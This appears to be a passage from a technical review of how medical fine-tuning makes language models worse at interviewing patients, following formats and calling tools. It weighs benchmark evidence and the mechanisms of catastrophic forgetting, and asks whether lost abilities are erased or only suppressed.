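Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIQ*, found an early version of the problem in models that are now old. They gave each model a MedQA question with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, then let it answer or question a simulated patient. In most cases the models asked nothing, and on average the option to ask lowered accuracy by 11.3% in relative terms, compared with answering immediately from the same facts.

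| Condition (% correct on MedQA cases) | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 84.7 | 55.8 |
| Age, sex and complaint, no questions allowed | 58.5 | 45.6 |
| Same facts, questions allowed | 55.1 | 42.2 |
| Same facts, best prompting method | 60.9 | 50.2 |

The best prompting method had the model explain and rate its confidence before each turn, and keep asking questions until the rating was high enough. This closed about half of the gap between GPT-3.5's performance and its performance with the complete record, but only about a tenth of the gap for Llama 3 70B. Since prompting doesn't change a model's weights, GPT-3.5 must already have had some question-asking skill that it did not use by default.

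GPT-3.5 also used the answers badly. When Li and colleagues deleted its repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as an ordinary paragraph, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. They suggest that models have more experience with documents than with dialogue. If so, models lack practice at reading conversations as well as at leading them.

*AutoMedic* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2025) ran a similar comparison on newer models and six collections of medical questions. Software turned each suitable question into a patient profile. The model under test then had up to 20 turns to question the patient and ask a simulated staff member for test results before answering the original question. All nine models, six general and three medical, were less accurate this way than when they read the whole case.

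Scores on written cases still predicted scores in conversation fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 across all models, 0.63 for the medical models, and 0.94 for the two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Oh and colleagues suggest that poor fine-tuning stops some medical models from using their knowledge in conversation. That is plausible, but a correlation from three models is weak evidence for it.

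Their main accuracy score can also make missing practice look like a loss. It multiplies accuracy in conversation by the ratio of that accuracy to accuracy on written cases:

$$S_{\text{ACC}}=A_{\text{conv}}\times\frac{A_{\text{conv}}}{A_{\text{written}}}.$$

Suppose a general model gets 60% in conversation and 70% on written cases, for a score of 0.51. Medical training then raises its written accuracy to 80% and changes nothing else. The model's score falls to 0.45, although it has lost no ability.

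*MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that the weakness persists. It tested fifteen models on the same cases, presented as records and as consultations, and accuracy again fell sharply in the consultations. Accuracy stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns. Resident physicians were nearly twice as accurate as the models in fewer turns, so the simulated patients could provide the necessary information. The models often stopped too early or missed the findings that would have settled the diagnosis.

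Part of the drop may come from the model answering too soon. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) found that models that held back their diagnosis became better at correcting their mistakes as the conversation went on. Better instructions might fix some of this early answering without training.

### Why a list of ten diseases helped

Sun and colleagues tried to find which part of a consultation goes wrong. They divide diagnosis into two phases. A doctor first takes a history and lists the likely diseases, then uses further questions and tests to choose between them. The researchers tested models on 2,500 cases from a Chinese hospital and 2,500 from US intensive care in MIMIC.

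On the MIMIC cases, DeepSeek R1 named the right disease 38% of the time after reading the complete admission record. It did much worse when it had to interview the patient. But when the researchers gave it a list of ten high-risk diseases that included the right one, its accuracy in interviews rose to 43%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models plan acceptably once they know which diseases to consider, and that their main weakness is forming a first suspicion from incomplete information. This makes sense, because the answer to a good question separates the likely diseases, and a model with no good candidates has little basis for choosing its next question or test.

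The comparison between 43% and 38% is not fair, though, because R1 did not have the list of ten diseases when it read the complete records. The cases cover 512 diseases, so the list rules out most of the possible answers. The result therefore does not show that R1 diagnoses better by interviewing than by reading.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained two small networks on hospital records, one to choose questions about the current illness and one to estimate which diseases were likely. A general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used both networks to hold the conversation. After ten questions, the system gave R1 the ten diseases it rated most likely, which might not include the right one. R1 then continued the interview and got 36% right on MIMIC and 42% on the Chinese cases, close to the 38% and 39% it got from complete records. No language model's weights changed,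 so the improvement came from added experience, not from restoring a lost skill.

Most of that experience was in diagnosis, not questioning. On the Chinese cases, Qwen2.5's first guess was right 34% of the time after its own interviews and 37% after reading interviews the two networks had guided. The full system reached 49%. Sun and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the improvement to better questions. Some of the rest may come from knowing which diseases are common at each hospital, since the training and test patients came from the same places.

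### Medical models that scored zero

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five small medical models on HealthBench-Hard, the 1,000 hardest cases in HealthBench. A reply earns points for each criterion it meets, such as asking about a missing symptom, and loses points for harmful or misleading content. The benchmark reports a total below zero as zero.

All five medical models scored zero. Wang and colleagues blame the form of the models' training data, mostly structured questions with answers or reasoning, which gave them little practice at gathering information or telling a patient when to seek urgent help. But the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also scored zero.

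| Model | Accuracy | Communication quality | Instruction following | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general) | 6.4 | 45.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| m1-7B-23K | 6.1 | 45.5 | 31.7 | 0 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 6.2 | 45.1 | 31.9 | 0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 8.9 | 47.0 | 32.6 | 0 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 7.9 | 51.0 | 26.8 | 0 |
| MedReason-8B | 5.5 | 25.1 | 15.3 | 0 |

The three 7B medical models probably started from Qwen2.5-7B models, and they score almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on every measure. The insufficient-exposure hypothesis predicts this result, since it holds that medical training neither taught the missing skill nor removed much. MedReason-8B scores much lower on communication and instruction following, which could be a real loss.

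There are two reasons for caution. A total of zero cannot fall further, so a loss could go undetected. The paper also gives the same communication and instruction-following scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a much larger Qwen3 model, so one of those rows may contain a copying error.

Wang and colleagues then trained a model with RL on medical dialogues. For each dialogue, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for a good next reply, using related HealthBench criteria from outside the Hard set as examples. The model wrote eight replies, and a second language model checked each one against the rubric. The reward for reply $o$ to dialogue $q$ was

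$$R(q,o)=\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[\text{reply } o \text{ meets criterion } j],$$

where the weight $w_j$ is positive for good behaviour and negative for bad. Training made replies that beat the average of their group more likely.

| Model | Total | Completeness | Context awareness | Communication quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 57.5 |
| After RL on about 2,000 dialogues | 27.5 | 38.1 | 16.8 | 45.3 |
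| After RL on about 8,000 | 33.6 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 46.7 |
| After RL on about 28,000 | 37.3 | 48.9 | 31.3 | 42.1 |

The large gain in this matched comparison shows that a small general model can learn much of what HealthBench-Hard rewards from a few thousand dialogues. The result may not carry over to the medical models that scored zero, because Wang and colleagues started from a different, general model. The training also lowered communication quality by 12 to 15 points at the smallest and largest data sizes, which the researchers attribute to rubrics that encouraged long, defensive replies.

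Wang and colleagues also checked whether the starting model could already write good replies occasionally. They sampled 40 replies per dialogue from each model, and even the starting model's best replies usually fell short of what the trained model could reach. This is some evidence that training taught a new skill rather than bringing out a hidden one, although the test used the same dialogues as the smallest training run.

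HealthBench-Hard is also a limited test of interviewing, because it grades only the next reply in a conversation.

### Practice with simulated patients

Baichuan-M2, the medical model that stayed in role well on MAQuE, had far more interactive practice. *Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, which had been pretrained but not trained for conversation. The team first continued its pretraining on medical, general and mathematical text in a ratio of 2:2:1, then ran SFT on 2 million examples, only about a fifth of them medical. The examples included conversations between a simulated doctor and a simulated patient.

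The RL had three stages. The first used problems whose answers a program could check, the second graded open-ended medical replies against rubrics, and the third had the model act as a doctor talking with simulated patients. Each patient had a medical record, a personality and a social background. One part of the simulator wrote the patient's replies, another checked them against the record, and a third decided when to end the conversation. A separate model wrote new criteria as the conversation developed, and these determined the reward for the doctor's next reply.

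Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench-Hard, when GPT-5 was the only other model above 32. Of the models compared, it also scored highest on HealthBench's context-seeking cases, which test whether a model asks for missing information. It scored about the same as Qwen3-32B on general tests, for example 86.0 against 85.0 on IFEval. The similar general scores are reassuring for users, but the two models are not a matched comparison.

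It is unclear how much training with simulated patients helped, because Dou and colleagues do not give scores from before and after that stage, and the model had already trained on dialogues and rubrics. They also trained it on fragments of conversations, because complete ones could become repetitive or make the simulated patient switch roles. They list planning across a whole consultation as future work, along with better questioning, tool calls and searches for outside information. Baichuan-M2 is therefore good evidence that a medical model can be strong in conversation, but it does not show that practice with simulated patients solved the problem of planning a consultation.

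### Which findings need forgetting?

Much of the evidence requires no loss, but some of it is hard to explain without one.

| Finding | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| General models do worse in conversation than on written cases | Missing practice is enough |
| A list of likely diseases helps DeepSeek R1 | Missing practice is enough |
| Small medical models and a general model all score zero on HealthBench-Hard | Missing practice is enough, though the zeros could hide a loss |
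| Rubric-based RL improves Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Missing practice is enough |
| OpenBioLLM-70B and UltraMedical-70B interview worse than other companies' and newer general models | Fits both |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and UltraMedical-8B obtain fewer facts on MAQuE than their likely starting models | Needs a loss, if the pairs are right |
| Llama models become less consistent across turns after legal fine-tuning | Needs a loss |

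Sun and colleagues did not test the model that OpenBioLLM-70B was fine-tuned from, so their results for it fit both explanations. On MIMIC, OpenBioLLM-70B's first guess was right in 14% of cases, compared with 23% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is newer than that starting model. The Chinese cases added another difficulty because OpenBioLLM-70B's medical training was in English.

AutoMedic offers a slightly better hint of a loss. Med42-v2-70B, a medical model probably built on Llama 3 70B, sometimes answered its own questions without waiting for the patient. Llama 3 70B scored highest of any model for following the simulation's rules. Too little medical practice would make Med42's questions weak, but it would not make the model answer them itself. The distilled 70B version of DeepSeek R1, which has no medical fine-tuning, also ended conversations too soon. Oh and colleagues suspect that SFT on synthetic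 reasoning damaged its communication. So the narrow form of the training may matter more than its medical content.

Larger models may lose less. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B was among the best models on AutoMedic, and in Sun and colleagues' test it made initial diagnoses at least about as well as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a close relative of its likely starting model. The 7B version did poorly on MAQuE, but its likely starting model did not do well there either. If that was in fact its starting model, medical training worsened interviewing skills that were already weak.

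### An experiment that would separate them

The cleanest test would be to train three models from the same general model: one only on medical questions and answers, one only on consultations, and one on the questions and then the consultations. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and DoctorAgent-RL are rough versions of the first two. Nobody seems to have made the third by training HuatuoGPT-o1-7B on the consultations used for DoctorAgent-RL. Training all three afresh would be better because it would remove the doubt about HuatuoGPT-o1's starting model.

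The researchers should save checkpoints throughout the medical training and test each one in simulated consultations, with a separate model making the diagnosis, as on MAQuE. They should also train the starting model and the medically trained model on the same interactive data, in several amounts, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 consultations. The test patients should preferably come from a different simulator, since a model can learn patterns specific to the simulator it practised with.

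Suppose the starting model obtains 40% of the relevant facts, medical training lowers this to 30%, and training the starting model on consultations alone raises it to 75%. Forgetting then accounts for a loss of 10 points, and too little practice accounts for the 35 points between 40% and 75%. If a model trained on medicine and then on consultations also reaches 75%, practice can make up for the loss. If it stops at 60%, the medical training has also made the model harder to teach, and a developer should not rely on adding consultations afterwards.

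The same models should also be tested on interaction tasks outside medicine that the starting model handles well, such as finding and changing a customer's order. If medical training makes the model worse at these, a lack of practice at medical interaction tasks cannot be the reason, because the starting model did well without it.

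## How does learning one domain damage other abilities inside the network?

All of a model's abilities share the same weights, so an update that improves medical answers can change how the model does everything else. The harm depends on the size and direction of the change, and training only on medical answers does not steer updates in directions that preserve other abilities. Researchers disagree about which part of the network is damaged, and the location seems to depend on the training data.

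### When two losses conflict

Training lowers a loss by using its gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each number is a slope, which tells how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope. If $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the new data and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the step is $\Delta=-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$. For a small step, the loss on an old task changes by about

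$$g_{\text{old}}\cdot\Delta=-\eta\;g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The product $g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$ multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. Suppose increasing one weight would lower the loss on cardiology questions but raise it on arithmetic. The slopes have opposite signs, so their product is negative, and training on cardiology moves that weight in a direction that hurts arithmetic. For other weights, the slopes have the same sign, and the change helps both tasks. The old loss rises if the negative products outweigh the positive ones.

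Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested whether stronger gradient conflict leads to more forgetting, using four sets of exam questions, including MedQA. They trained each model on the questions it had got wrong, then rechecked the ones it had got right. Among the previously correct questions with a negative gradient product, they compared the third with the strongest conflict to the third with the weakest. Qwen2.5 7B lost 46.0% of its correct MedQA answers in the strong-conflict group and 1.2% in the weak-conflict group. The pattern held for most models and tests, but barely for Llama 3.2 3B on MedQA, where the figures were 12.6% and 11.1%.

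For Qwen2.5 7B on MedQA, the conflicting weights made up 51% of the total but contributed about twice as much to the product as the weights that agreed. When Yang and colleagues froze the conflicting weights, all five models learned at least as many new MedQA answers as before and forgot none of the old ones. This is good evidence that the conflicts caused the forgetting, although the researchers used the same set of old questions to choose the weights and to measure the result.

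### Steep and flat directions

After long pretraining, the old loss is usually near a minimum, where its slopes are close to zero. The gradient product is then small, and curvature matters more. Curvature is how fast the slope itself changes as the weights move. A matrix $H$, the Hessian, holds the curvatures for all the weights, and adding it gives a better approximation:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta+\Delta)-L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\approx g_{\text{old}}\cdot\Delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta.$$

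The last term is half the squared length of the step, multiplied by the curvature in the direction of the step.

Take a network with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, both measured from the old optimum, with curvatures of 100 and 1:

$$L_{\text{old}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(100a^2+b^2\right).$$

A step of 0.1 along $a$ adds $\tfrac12\times100\times0.01=0.5$ to the old loss. The same step along $b$ adds 0.005, a hundred times less. A step along $b$ would have to be ten times as long to increase the old loss as much. So the distance between the old and new weights is a poor guide to forgetting unless the direction is also known.

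Now suppose the new task only requires that $a+b=0.1$, with the loss $L_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12(a+b-0.1)^2$. Moving $b$ alone would solve it and add only 0.005 to the old loss. But $L_{\text{new}}$ has the same slope for both weights, so gradient descent moves them equally and stops at $a=b=0.05$. This solves the new task perfectly but raises the old loss by 0.126, about 25 times as much as moving $b$ alone would.

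The example also connects the two terms in the approximation. The old loss has no slope at the old optimum, so the first small update does not conflict with the old task. Once $a$ has moved, the old loss has a slope of $100a$ in that direction, and every further update that way raises it. Elastic weight consolidation, a classic remedy for forgetting, therefore penalises changes most for the weights that matter most to the old task.

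Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the curvature formula on language models with 60 million weights fine-tuned on computer code. The formula usually overestimated the rise in the old loss. It was close when fine-tuning took small steps and much less accurate when the steps were large. They also pretrained models with a method that seeks flatter regions of the loss. At the same fine-tuning loss, the old loss rose by about 0.1 in these models, compared with 0.5 in ordinary ones. These models also had lower curvature along the fine-tuning path, as the theory predicts.

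Both terms describe small weight changes, but fine-tuning can make larger ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a curvature-based bound on forgetting in 2020, but *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) points out that it becomes useless when the weights move far enough. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026), Su and Zhang built a slope-based model that predicted the effects of small weight changes with correlations of at least 0.97 in their main tests, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. Making Qwen3-0.6B forget a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any on which they had validated the predictions. The formulas explain how the damage starts, but they can't reliably predict which abilities a medical model will have lost by the end of training.

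### Why the new data do not correct the damage

Abro and Tahir (2026) note in *Spectral Unforgetting* that the usual fine-tuning loss has no term for preserving unrelated abilities. If an update damages an ability that is not needed for the training data, the loss stays the same, so there is no error signal to correct the damage.

Training on exam answers can also work directly against other kinds of reply. For each token $t$ that could come next, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is

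$$p_t-\mathbb{1}[t=y],$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to $t$, and $y$ is the correct next token. Each training step therefore raises the score of the correct token and lowers every other score, more strongly for tokens the model considered likely.

Consider what this means for three abilities that exam answers do not exercise:

- **Asking questions.** In exam data, every example reply is an answer. If a model starts diagnosing patients who have said only that their chest hurts, the training loss does not rise, because no such patient appears in the data. And if the model gives some probability to "When did it start?" after an exam case, training lowers it.
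- **Stopping to call a tool.** After a tool call, a model must stop until the software returns the result. Exam answers never pause like this. A model could begin to invent blood results without any effect on its exam loss.
- **Following a format.** Exam answers normally use one or two fixed formats. A model can stop obeying requests for a 50-word summary or a particular file format, and nothing in the data would reveal it.

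This is an inference from how the training loss works, since nobody seems to have traced these three declines in ability through the weights of a medical model. But it would explain why adding general instructions to Apertus-70B's medical data restored most of its ability to follow instructions.

Abilities that fine-tuning doesn't exercise can stay the same or even improve. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on each of seven tasks, including MedQA, and tested every resulting model on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points, 55 rose by at least 3 points and 41 changed less. Some updates change the weights in directions that barely affect the other ability, and others improve something the tasks share, such as giving a clear final answer.

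### The output embeddings of rare tokens

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting in their experiments to the output embeddings, the vectors a language model stores for each token. In its last step, the model scores each token by how well the token's vector $w_t$ matches the model's internal state $h$.

When a model trains on Korean text, many English tokens are almost never the correct next token, so training keeps lowering their scores, as the formula above shows. Each change is tiny because the model already gives these tokens little probability, but nearly all the changes are in the same direction.

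Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, turns these tiny pushes into large movements. It sets each weight's step to

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is the gradient's typical size, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$. When the gradient keeps the same sign, $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ are about equal, so even a gradient of $5\times10^{-8}$ produces 83% of a full step. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, it produces only 0.05%. A weight with a gradient of $10^{-4}$ would still take half a step.

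Han and colleagues first trained six models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, on 40 million tokens of Korean each. They measured forgetting as the rise in each model's loss on English text and code. Then they repeated the training while freezing one group of weights at a time. In the five models that trained stably, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean as well as they had without freezing. Freezing weights with similarly small gradients in the input embeddings, or in the body of the network between the two sets of embeddings, made almost no difference.

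The body has far fewer of these weights, so Han and colleagues also froze an equal number of weights there. This reduced forgetting by 0.4% to 12.3%. Freezing body weights with larger gradients sometimes reduced forgetting more, but the models then learned less Korean.

They then trained all the weights and changed only $\epsilon$ for the output embeddings, from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$. The table shows the rise in loss on the old text, in nats per token.

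| Model | Rise with normal $\epsilon$ | Rise with larger $\epsilon$ | Forgetting removed (%) | Change in Korean learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.448 | 0.388 | 73.2 | +9.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8 | +10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9 | +5.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1 | +0.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8 | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4 | +1.8 |
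| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2 | +0.8 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3 | +1.1 |

The reported range of 39.4% to 67.9% excludes Pythia-160M, which collapsed at the learning rate that would have been selected under the rule. At that rate, the larger $\epsilon$ made its forgetting worse. The result for Pythia-410M is also less reliable. Over six runs instead of three, the average reduction was 32.7%, and the model learned 7.0% less Korean.

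This is strong evidence because the researchers changed one part of the training and measured the effect. It is less clear whether it applies to English-language medical training. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on English instructions, the larger $\epsilon$ removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, compared with 30% to 43% for Korean instructions. Training on long medical explanations in English probably resembles the English case, since it uses most common English tokens. Training on answer letters alone, which Han and colleagues didn't test, might not, because hardly any token except the letters would ever be correct. A special token that opens a tool call could also be at risk if the medical data never include one, but they didn't test this either.

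Their main measure was also next-token loss, which is weak evidence of how well a model can interview a patient. They tested Pythia-6.9B on five benchmark tasks after mathematics training. The average drop in score shrank from 3.21 points to 0.52 with a larger $\epsilon$, though this run used a different value of $\epsilon$ and mixed in some old data. The explanation also depends on Adam or a similar optimiser, so it may not hold for newer ones such as Muon.

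### Attention and feed-forward layers

A language model consists mainly of attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and store many facts. Researchers have found forgetting in both kinds of layer.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small network facts about invented people, such as their home towns, and then trained it on new people whose answers came from a limited set. Learning the new facts pushed the internal states for all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. When the researchers subtracted this shared shift from the network's output scores, the sudden drop in recall disappeared and only a slow decline remained. The shift came mostly from the attention weights that determine what information is passed on, and little came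 from those that determine which tokens it is taken from.

That network had no feed-forward layers, so the result cannot show that attention matters more than feed-forward layers. Palit and colleagues found a similar drop in networks with both attention and feed-forward layers. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts, then removed the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix. This brought back most of the old facts the model had stopped recalling, whereas removing a random direction did nothing. Exam data might cause a similar shift towards immediate answers, since every prompt calls for one, but Palit and colleagues tested only recall of facts.

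In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that training feed-forward layers did more damage. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it could recall before the training.

| Weights trained | New facts learned (%) | Other known facts still correct (%) |
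|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 78.0 |

Training only the attention layers led to much less forgetting, but the model also learned almost none of the new facts, so there was little new knowledge to interfere with the old. The comparison doesn't show which layers would forget less after learning the same amount.

Attention may also contribute to forgetting. In Han and colleagues' own experiments with Korean instructions, freezing all the attention layers in Pythia-410M removed 43% of the forgetting while barely reducing learning, compared with 30% for the larger $\epsilon$. They leave open whether attention causes a separate share of the damage. They also note that earlier researchers blamed early attention layers, lower layers or feed-forward layers, often because those weights had moved furthest or correlated with forgetting.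 But weights can move far without causing harm, as the two-weight example shows.

The optimiser may explain another disagreement. In the simplified model that Palit and colleagues used to explain their results, the output vectors for old answers barely changed. They trained that model with plain gradient descent, which takes a tiny step when the gradient is tiny, whereas Adam would take a larger one. Forgetting therefore probably has no single site, because where it occurs can change with the data, the architecture and the optimiser.

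### Is the network simply full?

Another possible explanation is limited capacity. A network can store only so much information, so once it is full, new knowledge has to replace old knowledge. A competing explanation is that the network has room for both, but optimisation reaches weights that damage the old abilities.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for the capacity account in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained models with 6 million weights on English and Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish with a penalty for changing their old predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve only by getting worse at English. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models often failed to reach the target in Spanish even after 100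 passes through the data. The penalty supplied a corrective signal, so the lack of one cannot explain this.

Limited capacity explains forgetting less well when the model is far below its storage limit. Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-1.5B up to a million invented facts, each placing a made-up location in a real country. A million choices of country take up about 8 million bits, and the model can hold at least 3 billion by the usual estimate of 2 to 4 bits per weight, which Marek and colleagues cite. Accuracy on old facts still fell by up to 39 points when the locations had names resembling real cities, such as "Bergadena", compared with at most 4 points when the names were random codes. The number of facts was the same, but the model represents Bergadena much like Milan, so changing one representation affects the other.

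Models that learn the same amount can also forget different amounts. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trained four models with about a billion weights to the same fine-tuning loss, and those trained with larger steps lost more general ability. Watts and colleagues found that models from flatter regions forgot less than ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. Both results suggest that fullness alone does not determine forgetting.

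Marek and colleagues accept that both accounts can be right. They found that smaller steps reduced forgetting, and that training a model on text it had generated nearly eliminated forgetting when the model had spare capacity. Long pretraining may both use up a model's spare capacity and leave it in a steeper region, which makes the two causes hard to separate in small models.

For large medical models, limited capacity is probably a minor cause. If each of the 600,000 medical examples used to train Apertus-70B added 1,000 bits of new information, a generous guess, the total would be 600 million bits. That is less than half a percent of what 70 billion weights can hold at 2 bits each, so even a full model would need to displace very little to make room. OLMo-2-32B has fewer than half as many weights, yet after training on the same examples it followed instructions almost as well as before,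 while Apertus-70B got much worse.

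## Is a lost ability erased or only suppressed?

Much of what looks lost after fine-tuning is still in the weights, and changing the prompt or training the model a little more can sometimes bring it back. For example, a theorem prover that had stopped calling tools started again after training on 100 examples. But quick recovery is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems, and the prover mostly did not regain its ability to use tools over several turns.

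### A theorem prover that stopped calling tools

Goedel-Prover-V2 is a model that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step. Its developers trained the general model Qwen3-32B with SFT on about 1.8 million formal mathematics examples, then with RL on Lean problems alone. Chung, Lin and colleagues measured how this training affected the model's tool calls in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026).

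Chung and colleagues tested the models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), whose tools include weather services, databases and file systems. Qwen3-32B averaged 89.4% on the main single-turn tests. The version of Goedel-Prover-V2 saved after SFT scored 4.6%, which the paper's abstract describes as "near zero". The final version, after RL, scored 18.1%. They say they do not fully understand why the two versions behave differently.

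To repair the model, they needed examples that combined tool calls with correct Lean proofs, and neither model could write them alone. Qwen3-32B called tools well, but only about 0.4% of its proofs compiled. Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote good proofs and called nothing. So the researchers combined the two:

1. Qwen3-32B worked on about 250,000 Lean problems with a search tool that finds theorems in Lean's mathematical library.
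2. The researchers kept its reasoning and searches but threw away its final proof.
3. Goedel-Prover-V2 read the searches and their results, then wrote a new proof. About 21% of these compiled.
4. The researchers kept an example only if the proof compiled and used at least one theorem that the search had found.

This produced about 18,000 examples. For the smallest training set, Chung and colleagues picked 100 of the best, favouring varied queries, repeated searches and proofs that used more of the retrieved theorems. They then ran SFT for 128 passes over these examples. The table shows the results for the version saved after SFT.

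| BFCL test (% correct) | Qwen3-32B | Goedel-Prover-V2 | After 100 examples | After 1,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the main single-turn tests | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 80.2 |
| Choosing between several tools | 96.0 | 9.0 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 88.5 |
| Tasks over several turns | 63.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| The same, with a missing detail to ask for | 38.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
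| Making no call when no tool fits | 80.0 | 95.8 | 21.7 | 36.3 | 49.2 |

The single-turn scores came back almost completely, even though every training example was about searching for Lean theorems.

The repair also helped on ProofNet, a set of 186 undergraduate-level mathematics problems, where a model solves a problem if any of its 32 attempts compiles. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 40 (21.5%) before the repair and 48 (25.8%) after training on 100 examples. Part of this gain comes from new information rather than a recovered skill. In 36 of the 48 solved problems, the proof used a retrieved theorem, such as a version of Wilson's theorem for finite fields, that the unrepaired model had never named in any of its ProofNet attempts. But on MiniF2F, a set of 244 olympiad-level problems, the repaired model solved five fewer than before, and the repaired version of the final RL model solved eleven fewer.

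### The merged models

Before making any training examples, Chung and colleagues tried to get tool use back by merging the SFT version of Goedel-Prover-V2 with Qwen3-32B. They used spherical interpolation, which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line:

$$\theta(t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{Goedel}}+\frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{Qwen}}.$$

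Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the two weight vectors, and $t$ is the share given to Qwen3-32B. They raised $t$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and tested each merged model on MiniF2F and ProofNet, instructing it to use the search tool. They measured the share of problems on which at least one attempt made a valid tool call.

As the share of Qwen3-32B in the merge grew, the model began making tool calls again but solved fewer problems, and no mixture kept both abilities strong. Merging the whole network at a single ratio was therefore a poor way to repair this model.

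### Does quick recovery prove suppression?

Chung and colleagues conclude that the mathematics training suppressed tool use but did not erase it. They argue that if the ability had been erased, recovery would grow in proportion to the amount of data, would not carry over to another call format, and would start from a model with no awareness of tools. They found the opposite in each case. Each argument has a weakness.

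Recovery leveled off at 100 examples, but the model saw each of them 128 times, for 12,800 presentations in total. Training used 32,000 presentations for the set of 1,000 examples and 18,000 for the set of 18,000. The plateau shows that different examples beyond the first 100 added little, which could also happen when a model learns something easy for the first time.

The formats were also more alike than Chung and colleagues imply. They contrast the "XML-style" calls in the Lean examples with BFCL's JSON, a common format for structured data. But the prompt in their appendix specifies a JSON object with the tool's name and arguments, wrapped in XML tags, so the model had practised writing JSON calls.

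Merged models mention tools well before they can call them, which suggests they have some awareness of tools. That awareness may come from Qwen3-32B, since a merged model contains some of its weights.

The table's second row gives a better argument for suppression. The Lean examples offered only one tool, so they could hardly have taught the model to choose between several, yet its score on that test rose from 9.0% to 92.5%. Whatever this choice requires must have survived the mathematics training. It may be little more than reading a description and matching it to a request, which a theorem prover also needs to do. Perhaps the only part that disappeared was the habit of writing a call when a tool is available. The model could have lost that habit entirely and still need little training to relearn it.

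The source of the examples also matters. Goedel-Prover-V2's starting model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the searches and the reasoning around them, so training on them pulled Goedel-Prover-V2 back towards its earlier behaviour. Examples from another model or from people might have worked less well.

The most helpful addition would be a control experiment that uses the same 100 examples to train a comparable model that had never learned to call tools. If that model also reached about 84%, the recovery would not be evidence that Goedel-Prover-V2 had kept any of its earlier ability. Chung and colleagues did not run this control, and they studied only models descended from Qwen3-32B.

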